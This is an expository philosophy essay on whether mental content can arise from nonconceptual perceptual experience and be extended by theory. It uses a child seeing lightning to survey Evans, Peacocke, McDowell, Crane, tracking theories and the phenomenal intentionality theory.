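# Whether Intentional Content Can Be Grounded in Nonconceptual Experience and Extended by Theory

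## The question and the ideas it rests on

Intentionality is the property of being about, or directed at, something. Beliefs, wishes, memories and perceptions have it, and philosophers disagree about where it comes from. Some think it begins with conscious experience. According to them, a person perceives things before she has concepts for them, and her first concepts get their subject matter from what she perceives. They hold that theories later let her think about things she has never perceived, including some she never could.

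A small child sees a flash in the night sky and has no word or category for it. A few years later she thinks of lightning as a thing in the sky that comes with storms. At school she learns that the flash is an electrical discharge, and she can then think about electric charge, which nobody has ever seen. What makes it true that her first experience is about the flash, and that her later thoughts are about lightning and charge? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates the question of why a mental state has any content at all from the question of why it has one content and not another. Someone might explain why the child's state is about the lightning and not the thunder without explaining why it is about anything.

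### The terms, applied to lightning

Aboutness differs from ordinary relations because a person can think about what does not exist. The girl might fear a thunderbolt that Zeus is going to throw. Her fear has content, which is what a mental state represents, or how it represents things as being. But it lacks reference, the relation between a thought, concept or word and the actual thing it picks out, because neither Zeus nor his thunderbolt exists. Two thoughts can also have the same reference but different content. At seven, she believes that lightning frightens the dog, but she does not believe that electrical discharges do, although lightning is an electrical discharge.

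An accuracy condition is how the world must be for a representation to be correct. The child's visual experience is accurate only if there is a bright flash over there. If she saw headlights reflected in the window, her experience misrepresents what is there. Some philosophers think this possibility of error is the distinguishing feature of intentionality in general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) reports, John Searle defined intentional states as those with conditions of satisfaction: truth for a belief, accuracy for a perception, and fulfilment for an intention.

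There was also something it was like for her to see the flash, which was sudden, very bright and a little to the left. Phenomenal character is what it is like for a subject to have an experience, and a creature can register things without it. A person in dreamless sleep senses the position of her limbs and shifts them, presumably without feeling anything. Mendelovici and Bourget (2022), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, point out that for some decades philosophers widely assumed that intentionality and the felt side of the mind were independent of each other, an assumption that the account examined here rejects.

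A concept is a constituent of thought that the thinker can recombine with others in judgement and inference. Once the girl has the concept of lightning, she can think that lightning is dangerous, that there was none yesterday, and that thunder will follow if there is some tonight. The small child could think none of these things. If her experience still represented the flash as bright and up there, it had nonconceptual content, which is content that a subject's state can have without her having the concepts needed to specify it.

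Narrow content depends only on a subject's intrinsic properties, while wide content also depends on her environment or community. Suppose an exact physical duplicate of the seven-year-old lives on a distant planet, where flashes in the sky look just like lightning but come from a process that has nothing to do with electricity. The two girls' thoughts have the same narrow content but different wide content, because one girl thinks about lightning and the other about whatever flashes over her planet. A theorist who wants experience to explain aboutness has to say which kind of content experience explains.

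The last idea is metaphysical grounding, the relation in which one fact obtains in virtue of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) gives the example that, on many views, words have their meanings in virtue of what speakers intend to communicate, and not the other way round. Metaphysical grounding is different from causation. Everyone can agree that the storm caused the child's experience, but the grounding claim, that her experience represents a flash in virtue of what the experience is like, is contested. Metaphysical grounding is also different from symbol grounding, which means connecting a system's symbols or internal states to what they stand for.

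### From appearances to electric charge

The idea that thought gets its objects from experience is old. Locke and Hume held that all cognition rests on perceptual experience. Philosophers in the Kantian tradition distinguished what experience supplies from the content of a thought, which results when the thinker applies concepts to experience. In 1874 Franz Brentano made directedness on an object the mark of every mental phenomenon, including the simplest sensations. He described the object as existing in the mind, though scholars still argue over what he meant. His student Edmund Husserl read this literally and objected that what a person sees is usually an ordinary thing that goes beyond her experience of it, and that when she hallucinates, the object does not exist, although her experience still has a sense. Husserl also argued that the judgements of everyday life and of science rest on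 "pre-predicative" experience, in which the perceiver has not yet applied general concepts to anything. Bertrand Russell proposed that a thinker is directly acquainted with rather few things and thinks of the rest by description, as whatever stands in a certain relation to something she is acquainted with.

Johannes Brandl, in *Intentionality, Information, and Experience*, breaks the modern form of the project, which he calls phenomenological semantics, into three tasks. Electric charge requires one more, so that a complete account must:

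1. describe appearances as such, in their phenomenal character alone;
2. explain how this character grounds the intentional content of experience;
3. explain how the intentional content of experience grounds the conceptual content of thought;
4. explain how theory extends thought to what no one has experienced.

The first difficulty is describing an appearance without describing its object. Brandl finds no way to say what the experience of a blinking red light is without saying that it is of a red light that is blinking, which describes the object. The same problem arises for the child and her flash. One response, which Brandl offers as a possible reading of Brentano, is that experience is directed by its very nature and that this directedness needs no explanation. Husserl instead separated an experience's content from its object, so that one can describe the experience while leaving open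 whether the object exists.

If the description of the appearance already includes a flash at some place in the sky, little is left to derive, and one may suspect that the theorist has assumed intentionality from the start. If the description leaves the flash out, the theorist has to explain how a bare quality of brightness becomes the appearance of a thing at a distance. The phenomenal intentionality theory holds that phenomenal consciousness constitutes some intentionality and that all the rest derives at least partly from it. Its defenders disagree in much the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that phenomenal states ground intentional states and are distinct from them, while others hold that the two are identical. On the identity view, the second task is more to defend that identity than to derive intentional states from phenomenal ones.

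Almost any theory of mind has to explain how experience leads to concepts, including theories that give phenomenal character no special role. The philosopher Fred Dretske, whose theory starts from information, argued that a two-year-old sees as well as an adult and lacks only the ability to exploit what she sees. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske 1983) summarises his view that sensory experience carries far more detail than any belief that comes out of it. Someone who recognises a flash as lightning keeps one piece of that detail and discards the rest, such as the flash's exact shape and position. The experience-based account adds that the concept gets its content from the content of the experience. Brandl warns that any such explanation may have to proceed concept by concept, and even person by person. His own concept of a dog may go back to meeting dogs and his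 concept of a sea gull to picture books, while for somebody else it may be the reverse. This makes it hard to rank concepts in general by how close they are to experience.

Extension by theory is a separate task because no perceptual experience presents electric charge. Sparks, shocks and the movement of a meter's needle are only its effects. Brandl mentions the possibility of founding thoughts about abstract objects and fictional characters on the felt qualities of imagining, but leaves open whether that would work. It looks unpromising for charge, because whatever the girl pictures, perhaps little spheres with plus signs on them, could just as well accompany a thought about something else. The theory she learned is a better candidate. "Charge" is a theoretical term, which means that a theory introduces it by stating what charge does, and she can think of charge as whatever does that.

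Philosophers who ground content in something other than experience also face this last task. One who thinks that causal relations give the girl her concepts of sparks and meters can appeal to the same theory to explain how she gets from those concepts to the concept of charge. So even if extension by theory works, that does not show that the starting point had to be experience.

### Tracking theory

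The main rivals to the account are tracking theories, on which causal, informational or historical relations between internal states and the environment fix content. On these theories, the child's state is about lightning because of how it is connected with lightning, whatever it is like to be in that state. The crudest version, on which a state represents whatever causes it, makes misrepresentation impossible. If camera flashes sometimes cause the same state that lightning causes, the state represents lightning-or-camera-flash, and the child who takes a camera flash for lightning has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits Jerry Fodor with the best-known statement of this difficulty, the disjunction problem.

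Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Fodor each make room for error in a different way. Dretske defines information by conditional probability. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F*, for a receiver who already knows *k*, when

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

He requires a probability of 1 because anything less would let information be lost along a chain: if each of two links has a probability of 0.91, the probability from end to end can fall below 0.9. Information in this sense cannot be false. Error becomes possible through learning. A brain state acquires the role of carrying information about lightning, and it fails in that role when a camera flash triggers it. Millikan appeals to biological function, and to the cooperation between a system that produces a signal and one that consumes it. A frog's eyes and visual brain produce a signal, and the mechanism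 that shoots out the tongue consumes it. In ancestral frogs, this mechanism did its job of feeding the frog when the signal coincided with food, so the signal represents frog food, and it misrepresents when the passing object is inedible. Fodor appeals to dependence among causal laws. Camera flashes trigger the girl's lightning-state only because lightning does. Breaking the link with lightning would therefore break the link with camera flashes too, but the link with lightning would survive without the one with camera flashes. The state represents lightning because the other causes depend on it.

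None of these proposals is generally accepted. Fodor objected to Dretske that a camera flash during the learning period would also have triggered the state, so the girl might equally have learned to represent lightning-or-camera-flash. The theorist could rule this out by appealing to what her teacher intended, but that intention is itself a mental content that needs explaining. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises a problem for all of these proposals. Perhaps nothing is really coloured, and colour experience misrepresents the world in the same way every time. Theories that derive a state's content from what it regularly responds to have difficulty counting this as error.

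These difficulties are real, but they don't show that the experience-based approach is right. Brandl examines two attempts to show that the information-based approach is fundamentally flawed. Jonathan Lowe argues that creatures or machines without conscious experience cannot have genuine thoughts, and Uriah Kriegel argues that causal relations cannot explain thought about things that do not exist. Brandl concludes that each argument either relies on a premise that only a supporter of the experience-based approach would grant or misdescribes the information-based approach, which can use causal relations to explain perception and memory, and further cognitive functions to explain thought about Zeus. Both sides might even be right, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, phenomenal consciousness could itself turn out to consist in tracking.

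### Learning a concept and fixing its reference

The claim that thought "bootstraps" itself out of experience can be about learning, meaning how a person acquires a new concept, or about reference, meaning what makes that concept a concept of one thing and not another. Psychologists and philosophers who discuss learning use the term "conceptual bootstrapping" for a process whose result can express what the learner's earlier concepts could not.

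How someone acquires a concept need not determine what it means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of Fodor gives the example of someone who comes to apply a mental symbol to dogs although all her training was with foxes. This would be an odd way to learn, but it should not make the symbol mean *fox*. Fodor therefore required the dependence between causal laws to hold at a single time, regardless of which link arose first. Similarly, a pupil may need a teacher's comparison with water in a pipe to understand electric current, but that does not make her concept of current a concept of water.

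Some theorists hold that a concept's origin fixes its reference. On the causal theory that Brandl sketches, a concept refers to the kind of thing that first caused the thinker to form it. Picture books pose a problem for this theory, because ink on paper caused the child's concept of a sea gull. The theorist will want to trace the causal chain back through the illustrator to the birds. Whether or not that succeeds, the claim that the history of learning also settles reference needs an argument.

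The difference also matters for reading Lowe. He holds that phenomenal character grounds the intentional content of perception through a complicated relation that arises partly from the subject's history of perceptual learning. This could mean that learning changes how things look to her, and that her experience has its present content in virtue of how things look to her now. Or it could mean that the content consists partly in the history itself. Phenomenal character does all the grounding only on the first reading. On the second, the content is partly grounded in the sort of historical relation that tracking theorists favour. A duplicate of the girl, created a moment ago with no history of learning, might then see the same flash in the same way but differ from her in what the experience represents.

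## How experience can represent without concepts

The small child who sees the flash has no concept of lightning, and perhaps none of the sky. For her later concepts to get their subject matter from her experience, the experience must already represent something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) credits Gareth Evans with introducing the idea of nonconceptual content into analytic philosophy in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982).

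### Evans's informational states

Evans thought of perception, memory and testimony as ways of gathering information, and of judgement and reasoning as more sophisticated activities that use it. A perceptual mechanism produces states about whatever object served as its input, and if the mechanism is accurate, their content matches that object's properties. He declined to define these informational states as inclinations to believe, because people often go on seeing an illusion after they have stopped believing in it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even to someone who has measured them.

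Evans's main example was hearing where a sound comes from. Bermúdez and Macpherson explain in *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience* that he thought an animal's auditory state has spatial content in a loose sense if it belongs to a set of states that vary systematically with the direction of sounds. For the direction to have any significance for the animal, the state must also have the right links to behaviour, as when a rat swims towards the place where it hears a sound. The rat needs no concept of direction for this. In Evans's view, a subject uses concepts only when making a judgement.

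Evans allowed that the rat's state has content but denied that the rat has an experience. He held that an informational state is a conscious experience only if it "serves as the input to a thinking, concept-applying and reasoning system". His example was blindsight. People with this condition report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they do much better than chance when an experimenter makes them guess what is there. If Evans was right, the small child has information about the flash but no experience of it until she can think, so her first concepts can't come from experience.

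Bermúdez and Macpherson reply that Evans had the order of explanation backwards. Blindsight patients can't use the information in their deliberations because they don't experience it, and it doesn't follow that a creature that never deliberates experiences nothing. This seems right about blindsight, but removing Evans's reason for denying the child an experience doesn't show that she has one. Bermúdez and Macpherson suggest that a perceptual state is an experience when it presents information in a form that the creature can use to start and control its actions. Infants and animals could meet that condition.

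### Peacocke's scenarios

Christopher Peacocke has given the most developed account of what a nonconceptual content is. Suppose that the child is looking at a red square card on a white wall, and that one corner of the card points straight up. Peacocke's method specifies the content of her experience as follows:

1. Choose an origin and axes on her body, for instance the centre of her chest, with axes running forwards, sideways and upwards.
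2. Take each point in her visual field that she can just tell apart from its neighbours. State whether there seems to be a surface there and, if so, its orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation. The points between her and the wall are empty. A little further on there is a solid, upright, strongly saturated red surface, with white all around it.
3. Collect all the ways of filling the space around her that agree with these values.
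4. Count the experience as correct if the real scene is among them.

In symbols, let *E*(*p*) be what the experience presents at point *p*, and let *s*(*p*) be what a possible filling *s* of the space has at that point. Then

content = { *s* : *s*(*p*) agrees with *E*(*p*) at every point *p* that she can discriminate },

and the experience is correct if and only if the actual filling belongs to this set. The set has many members because her experience leaves open what is inside the wall and what is behind her back. If she is really looking into a mirror and the card is behind her, the actual filling is not in the set and her experience is incorrect.

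The child can see the card without concepts such as *saturation*, though the theorist needs them to describe her experience. She sees the card as being just that far away, not as a number of centimetres or inches away. Only the theorist's description uses a unit.

A scenario doesn't capture everything about how the card looks. The child might see it as a tilted square or as an upright diamond, and these are different experiences even though the same ways of filling the space fit both. Peacocke therefore added a second layer of content made up of protopropositions, which contain objects, properties and relations but no concepts. The child perceives the card's symmetry about the lines that bisect its sides when it looks like a square, and about the lines that bisect its angles when it looks like a diamond. She can do either without a concept of symmetry or of an angle. Michael Tye thinks the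 experience represents a further property of the card, such as being tilted in one case and upright in the other, so he explains the difference without appealing to ways of perceiving a shape. Either explanation gives the experience accuracy conditions without using any of the child's concepts.

Neither Peacocke nor Tye thereby explains why the child's experience has this content. Someone could follow all four steps and still agree with Millikan that biological function is what connects the experience with this set of fillings.

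### Fineness of grain and "that shade"

The most discussed argument for nonconceptual content starts from the fact that people can see more shades of colour than they have concepts for. Suppose that a second card, in a very slightly different red, hangs beside the first, and call the two shades red27 and red29. An adult who isn't an expert on colour can see that the cards differ, but she has no concept of red27 or red29 and judges both cards to be red. Evans doubted that we even understand the suggestion that people have a colour concept for every shade they can tell apart. A single pair of shades like this one is enough for the argument. If the adult's experience represents red27 and she has no concept of red27, her experience has nonconceptual content.

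John McDowell answered in *Mind and World* (1994) that she does have a fine enough concept. She can look at the card and think of its colour as *that shade*. This demonstrative concept is exactly as specific as what she sees, because the card in front of her supplies the shade. When she goes on to judge that the card is red, she moves from a more specific concept to a less specific one, and the kind of content stays the same.

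One reply is that people can distinguish more shades than they can remember. This matters because a thinker must be able to use a concept in later thoughts, and McDowell agrees that *that shade* has to involve an ability to recognise the shade again. If someone takes both cards away and then brings one back, the adult may be unable to say which it is, although she saw the difference clearly a few seconds earlier. Peacocke, Sean Kelly and others conclude that she perceived the shades without having recognitional concepts of them. Bill Brewer would revise the recognition requirement, and Philippe Chuard argues that no version of it is necessary. Brewer and Chuard have a point, because while she is looking at the card she can think, "That shade is darker than the other one, and it would suit the kitchen." For those few seconds the concept recombines with others in judgement and inference. The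 two sides disagree about whether a few seconds are enough.

In an influential 2000 paper, Heck raised a different problem. Surely someone looking at a colour can think of it as *that shade* because she sees it. If so, she must see it before she has the concept, and the concept can't be what gives her experience its content. Brewer replies that to see the shade just is to entertain a content that includes the concept *that shade*, so seeing it does not cause her to have the concept. This is consistent, but it makes it hard to explain how an infant could acquire such a concept by looking. Heck also described someone who seems to see a shade that exists nowhere in nature and that she has never experienced before. Her experience is of a quite specific colour, but there is nothing for "that" to pick out.

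Kelly added that a wall partly in sunlight looks evenly coloured, yet its sunlit and shaded parts look different. *That colour* picks out the same colour in both parts, so it does not capture the difference. Peacocke also believes in nonconceptual content, but he thought that concepts of illumination could capture the difference.

Even if McDowell is right about demonstrative concepts, he has only answered an objection to conceptualism. Annalisa Coliva and José Luis Bermúdez both point out that being able to conceptualise everything we see is different from needing those concepts to see it, and the conceptualist has to show that we need them.

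### The waterfall illusion

If you watch a waterfall for a while and then look at a stone beside it, the stone seems to drift upwards. It also seems to stay where it is, since it doesn't appear to move relative to anything around it. Tim Crane (1988) argues in *The Waterfall Illusion* that this is a single experience with a contradictory content. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, the conflict is between how the lines look and what the perceiver believes about them.

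Crane's argument uses a test, derived from Gottlob Frege, for distinguishing concepts. If someone can rationally judge that a thing is *F* and that it is not *G*, then *F* and *G* are different concepts. By this test, *lightning* and *electrical discharge* are different concepts. If the contents of experiences consisted of concepts, the same test should apply to them. Someone who sees the stone as moving and as not moving would then need two different concepts, but only one concept, *moving*, seems to be involved. Crane concluded that the content of experience does not consist of concepts. One of his targets was Peacocke, who in 1983 still held that having an experience requires having the concepts that make up its content.

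Crane didn't claim that his argument was decisive. Perhaps the experience switches very quickly between motion and rest, though it doesn't seem to. Or perhaps there are two concepts after all, such as *intrinsically moving* and *moving relative to other objects*. Against this, Crane mentions a spiral on a record turntable, which seems to turn backwards when the turntable stops. The spiral's position relative to other objects plays no part in producing the illusion. He also asks why the experience should seem contradictory if two concepts are involved.

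Hugh Mellor thought that the illusion supported the opposite conclusion. The stone seems both to be moving and not to be moving, and he saw no way for an experience to contain that contradiction without containing the concept of motion. He suggested that people have one perceptual mechanism for detecting that something is moving at an instant and another for detecting that it has moved from one place to another, and that the two produce conflicting experiences in the illusion. Crane (1988), in *Concepts in Perception*, accepts that there may be two mechanisms but places the contradiction in the output of the visual system, which can have content without possessing concepts, as a thermometer can indicate 70 degrees without having the concept of a degree. Serrano (2020), in *Conceptualism and Contradictory Experiences*, defends a conceptualist answer to Crane.

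This seems a weaker argument than the one from shades of colour. If Mellor is right about the mechanisms, there may be two conflicting contents, much as when a stick in water looks bent and feels straight. A single contradictory content would also be awkward for Peacocke, because no way of filling the space around the perceiver has the stone both moving and not moving. The set of fillings would be empty, so all contradictory experiences would have the same scenario. He would have to find the contradiction in the protopropositions.

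### Animals and infants

Peacocke came to regard the perception of animals and infants as the most important reason to believe in nonconceptual content. A monkey and a person may both see a brown tree in green grass. If their experiences are alike and the monkey has no concepts of trees or colours, then the monkey's experience has nonconceptual content. The person's experience does too, to the extent that it is the same as the monkey's.

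Developmental psychologists have evidence that infants represent quite a lot. In an experiment that Renée Baillargeon published in 1987, infants of about four months watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. When the screen later seemed to pass through an object standing behind it, they became interested again, as if they had expected the object to stop it. Elizabeth Spelke thinks that infants who respond this way have an early concept of an object. Whether she is right depends partly on what a concept is. Someone who thinks that having a concept of objects only takes the ability to tell them apart from other things will agree with her, but someone who thinks it also takes the ability to justify one's judgements will not. If concepts have to recombine freely in judgement and inference, and the infants track objects with a special-purpose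 system that they can't use for other kinds of thinking, then they probably lack a concept of an object.

Psychologists might still explain this behaviour without attributing any representation to the infants. The infants' renewed interest is evidence that they expected something, but it is much weaker evidence that there was something it was like for them to see the screen. This also leaves a gap for anyone who wants to begin with experience, though not for a tracking theorist, who doesn't need to show that the infants had an experience.

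### Nonconceptual states and nonconceptual contents

If people see shades they have no concepts for, and infants see objects without a concept of an object, then someone can be in a perceptual state without the concepts needed to specify its content. Heck pointed out that this doesn't yet show that the content differs in kind from the content of a belief. A child who sees that the sun is shining and an adult who believes it could be in states with exactly the same content, for instance the set of possible worlds in which the sun is shining, even though only the adult needs concepts to be in her state. State nonconceptualism is the claim that perceptual states don't require such concepts, and content nonconceptualism is the further claim that their contents differ in kind from those of beliefs.

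In *The nonconceptual content of experience*, Crane bases his case for nonconceptual content on inference. From the beliefs that *a* is *F*, that *b* is *F* and that *a* is not *b*, a thinker can infer that at least two things are *F*. To explain this, we have to suppose that the same element, *F*, occurs in several beliefs, and Crane takes a concept to be such an element. Perceptions don't enter into such inferences. Someone who sees at one time that a table is brown and at another that it is rectangular can infer the belief that it is both, but she can't infer a new perception.

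Bermúdez argues that state nonconceptualism is hard to maintain without content nonconceptualism. Something must explain why believing requires concepts and seeing doesn't, and the natural explanation is that beliefs and perceptions have different kinds of content. Josefa Toribio argues that a description of a state's content must be faithful to how the creature itself apprehends the world, so it would be wrong to attribute conceptual content to a creature without concepts.

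State nonconceptualism is enough to get the experience-based account started, since the account requires the child's experience to have content before she has concepts. If content nonconceptualism is also true, a child who acquires the concept of lightning can't just come to believe what she already saw, because beliefs and experiences have different kinds of content. The account must then also explain how nonconceptual content gives rise to conceptual content.

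### The myth of the given

Wilfrid Sellars used the phrase "the myth of the given" for the idea that experience could be a foundation for knowledge without depending on concepts. McDowell accuses Evans of believing in this myth and objects with a dilemma. If the child's experience has no conceptual content, it may cause her to believe that there is a flash, but it can't give her a reason to believe it, since on McDowell's view only conceptual states can stand in rational relations. If her experience does have conceptual content, it can justify the belief, but it can't be an independent base for explaining her concepts. McDowell accepts that experience is conceptual. Hutto reports in *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* that, for McDowell, someone who judges that things are as they look endorses conceptual content that her experience already had.

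Heck and others reply that nonconceptual contents can stand in evidential relations to beliefs, for example by making them more probable. Peacocke's scenarios illustrate one such relation. In every filling that fits the child's experience of the card, there is a red surface in front of her, so if the experience is accurate, the belief that something in front of her is red must be true. A conceptualist will object that this holds whether or not she appreciates it. Peacocke replies that part of what makes a concept the concept *square* is its relation to a certain nonconceptual way in which squares look. Someone who has this concept can judge that the card is square because it looks that way, and can ask whether its looking that way is a good reason. Brewer objects that Peacocke can explain how she appreciates the reason only by accepting a form of foundationalism, with all its difficulties.

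The dilemma is about justification, while the experience-based account is about where content comes from. The child's experience might settle what her thought is about without giving her a reason to believe it. But justification and the source of content are hard to separate if Peacocke is right that observational concepts depend on the experiences that justify their use.

McDowell's choice also raises a problem. People presumably get their first concepts of colours and shapes from seeing colours and shapes. This explanation would be circular if they needed those concepts to see colours and shapes in the first place. Adina Roskies argues that anyone who gives up the explanation is left with an unacceptable form of nativism, on which such concepts are innate.

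### Content in a creature with no concepts

An adult's experience might have nonconceptual content only because she also has concepts. The autonomy thesis is the claim that a creature with no concepts could have states with nonconceptual content. If the thesis were false, a newborn infant could not start from nonconceptual content alone.

In 1992 Peacocke argued against the autonomy thesis, which holds that a creature can have states with nonconceptual content without having any concepts. He argued that a creature whose states have genuinely spatial content must be able to recognise places it has been before and keep an integrated picture of its surroundings up to date as it moves. It therefore has to represent its own changing position, which he thought required at least a rudimentary concept of itself. Bermúdez replied that a creature can keep track of where it is without any such concept.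 An animal returning to its nest, for instance, needs information about its own location but needn't be able to think about itself. Peacocke answered that he had rejected autonomy only for scenario content, and that a creature without concepts might still have more primitive content, such as the ability-based content that Adrian Cussins describes. By 2002 he had accepted the thesis.

Bermúdez and Macpherson also offer a positive argument. They hold that having a concept requires being able to tell justified inferences from unjustified ones, which requires being able to give justifications, which in turn requires language. Creatures without language therefore have no concepts. But some of their behaviour makes sense only if they represent the world, so some of their representations are nonconceptual. This argument depends on a strict view of concepts. On a more lenient view, an animal that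 can distinguish food from other things already has a concept of food, so lacking language doesn't entail lacking concepts. Peacocke's change of mind is better evidence for autonomy, since he came to agree that even his demanding conditions on spatial content don't require a concept of oneself.

### Accuracy before thought

A theorist who uses nonconceptual content to explain concepts has to say what makes an experience accurate or inaccurate. Hutto describes a difficulty with this. If the theorist explains the content of experience in terms of truth and reference, she relies on notions that belong to thought, which she was supposed to be explaining. If she does without those notions, it becomes unclear whether the experience has accuracy conditions, and something without them hardly counts as content.

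A theorist can use her own concepts to describe what an infant sees, just as we can say that a tree's 70 rings indicate an age of 70 years although the tree has no concept of a year. Hutto's difficulty is instead about what makes the infant's experience accurate in some circumstances and inaccurate in others. Something must do so, and it can't be a judgement that the infant is not yet able to make.

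Hutto's own solution uses Millikan's appeal to biological function, which supplies a basic kind of correctness that falls short of truth. A bee's dance, for instance, fails if there is no nectar where it sends the other bees. This kind of correctness does not require thought, but it does not require experience either, because the explanation would be the same if bees had no experience. The child's experience of the flash therefore needs an accuracy condition that depends neither on her later thoughts nor on biological function alone, and the obvious place to look for one is in what the experience is like.

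## From the felt character of experience to things outside the mind

If what it is like to see the flash already determines what would make the experience accurate, we can explain the experience's content without appealing to the child's later thoughts or her evolutionary history. This is the central idea of the phenomenal intentionality theory, though its defenders disagree about how much it explains.

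The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on phenomenal intentionality, revised in May 2026, distinguishes three forms of the theory. According to the weak form, phenomenal consciousness constitutes some intentional states, such as seeing a flash. The moderate form adds that all other intentional states obtain at least partly in virtue of the phenomenal ones. According to the strong form, phenomenal consciousness constitutes every intentional state. Many tracking theorists can accept the weak form, because they identify phenomenal states with a certain sort of intentional state. Most defenders of the theory hold the moderate form. Few philosophers accept the strong form, though David Pitt, Katalin Farkas and Angela Mendelovici do. It has trouble accounting for beliefs a person isn't currently thinking about, such as a sleeping girl's belief that grass is green.

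Whether the theory is reductive depends partly on whether phenomenal states ground intentional states or are identical to them. Since nothing grounds itself, a phenomenal state that grounds an intentional one can't already be intentional, so grounding versions are reductive. An identity theorist can also offer a reduction if the phenomenal description is more fundamental, as "H2O" is more fundamental than "water". We should then be able to understand the phenomenal state without thinking of it as being about anything. An identity theorist who denies that we can do this can explain how other states get their content from experience, but not how experience gets its content.

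So only the reductive versions try to derive content from something that does not already have it. They need a stronger argument than the non-reductive versions do, because an argument might show that character and content always occur together without showing that character is more basic.

### Phenomenal duplicates

Horgan and Tienson (2002) ask you to imagine someone whose conscious life is exactly like yours from beginning to end. You know nothing else about her. She might live in your street, or she might be a brain in a vat. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

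1. Perceptual experiences have content that is inseparable from what they are like, so your duplicate's experiences share that content with yours.
2. She accepts what her experiences present, and accepting it feels the same and seems to her to play the same role as it does for you. She therefore has the same perceptual beliefs.
3. Given these beliefs, and given what her other thoughts are like, she also shares many of your beliefs about things she isn't perceiving.
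4. What it is like to be you therefore fixes much of the content of your perceptions and thoughts.

The first premise rests on looking closely at examples. The red of a pen looks like a feature of the pen, at some distance from you, and a pain can feel as if it is in a foot that a surgeon has amputated. Suppose you see a picture hanging crooked. Each of your duplicates has an experience that is accurate only if a picture is hanging crooked in front of her. Each would also check this in the same way. She might seem to fetch a level and find that the wall was uneven, or discover that the picture was a hologram. Horgan and Tienson take these shared ways of checking as good evidence that the experiences have the same content, though they don't think that having the same content consists in having the same ways of checking.

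They add that all this content is narrow. A distant object affects experience only by stimulating the sense organs, which send impulses to the brain, so your experience would be the same if something else produced the same impulses. If they are right, theories that derive all content from causes, evolution or learning leave out a basic kind of content.

A tracking theorist who thinks that phenomenal character itself consists in tracking will not accept this. The brain may be the last link in the causal chain, but it doesn't follow that the earlier links make no difference to what the experience is. A forged banknote can be physically identical to a real one and still not be money, because it has the wrong origin. It is harder to believe that experience depends on its origin in this way. Horgan and Tienson think introspection makes it self-evident that it doesn't, though their opponents would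 dispute that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if the argument succeeds, it supports only the weak form, because other intentional states might not depend on consciousness at all. The first premise also fits poorly with reductive versions, which must start from something that is not yet intentional.

### Looking as if there is a flash

Charles Siewert argues more directly that phenomenal character brings accuracy conditions with it. His example is of something X-shaped, but the argument works equally well for the child and her flash:

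1. If it seems to her just as it does when it looks to her as if there is a flash up there, then in virtue of this it does look to her as if there is a flash up there.
2. If it looks to her that way, she is right if there is a flash up there and wrong if there isn't.
3. So how it seems to her makes her assessable for accuracy.
4. Whatever makes someone assessable for accuracy has intentional content.
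5. So how it seems to her has intentional content.

The child doesn't need a concept of lightning for this, so it would be the sort of accuracy condition that the experience-based account needs. But it is doubtful whether how it seems to her sets the accuracy condition by itself. Some interpretation may always accompany the experience and supply the condition. Siewert argues at length against the possible sources of such an interpretation. Brie Gertler raises another possibility, that intentional properties automatically give rise to phenomenal ones. The two would then always occur together, but content would explain phenomenal character.

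The phenomenal state is also hard to describe. Uriah Kriegel's argument uses an experience with a "squarish" character, and this experience is inaccurate if nothing nearby is square. Ott (2016), in *Phenomenal Intentionality and the Problem of Representation*, notes that "squarish" might already describe the content, or might name a felt quality that we still have to connect with squares. This is the old difficulty of describing an appearance without mentioning its object, and only a reductive theorist has to solve it.

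### The brain in a vat

Imagine a brain that has never had a body. A computer gives it exactly the stimulation that the brain of a woman lying on a beach receives. It seems natural to say that the brain, like the woman, believes it is lying on a beach, and that its belief is false. The brain lacks the woman's causal connections to sand and sea, so the content they share can't depend on those connections. If phenomenal character best explains this shared content, we have an argument for the phenomenal intentionality theory.

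In *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, Loar considers another explanation, on which the brain and the woman have states that play the same roles in reasoning. He agrees that these roles help distinguish one thought from another, but he finds them too "blank" to explain how thoughts represent things to the thinker. Adding visual sensations that are not about anything wouldn't help, because he can't conceive of such sensations. When he tries to attend to his visual field alone, he finds objects and spaces.

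Robert Wilson objects that the intuition about the brain is itself theoretical and that many opponents of the theory will not share it. Loar claims only that the idea of internal intentionality makes sense, not that imagining the brain's experiences proves anything. This seems about right, since someone who already believes content depends on causal relations has no reason to trust what she imagines here.

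### Rabbits, undetached rabbit parts and quus

Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts. A person who points and says "rabbit" is therefore in causal contact with both, and it is hard to find anything in her brain, her behaviour or her surroundings that makes her think of the rabbit and not of its parts. Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about addition. Define "quus" by

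*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 has given answers that fit both plus and Kripke's function "quus", which matches plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Some defenders of the phenomenal intentionality theory argue that she still determinately means plus. On their view, what it is like for her to think the thought settles this, and no physical or functional fact does.

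Horgan and Tienson hold that what it is like to think that rabbits have tails differs from what it is like to think that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets. This requires cognitive phenomenology, a phenomenal character that belongs to thought and does not consist of images, inner speech or emotions. One of their examples is the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which someone may hear as about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. The sounds are the same, but the experience of hearing them seems different. Thinking also does not always involve words. Someone working in a garage may reach for a tool in a cabinet, conscious that it is there, while all her words are about something else.

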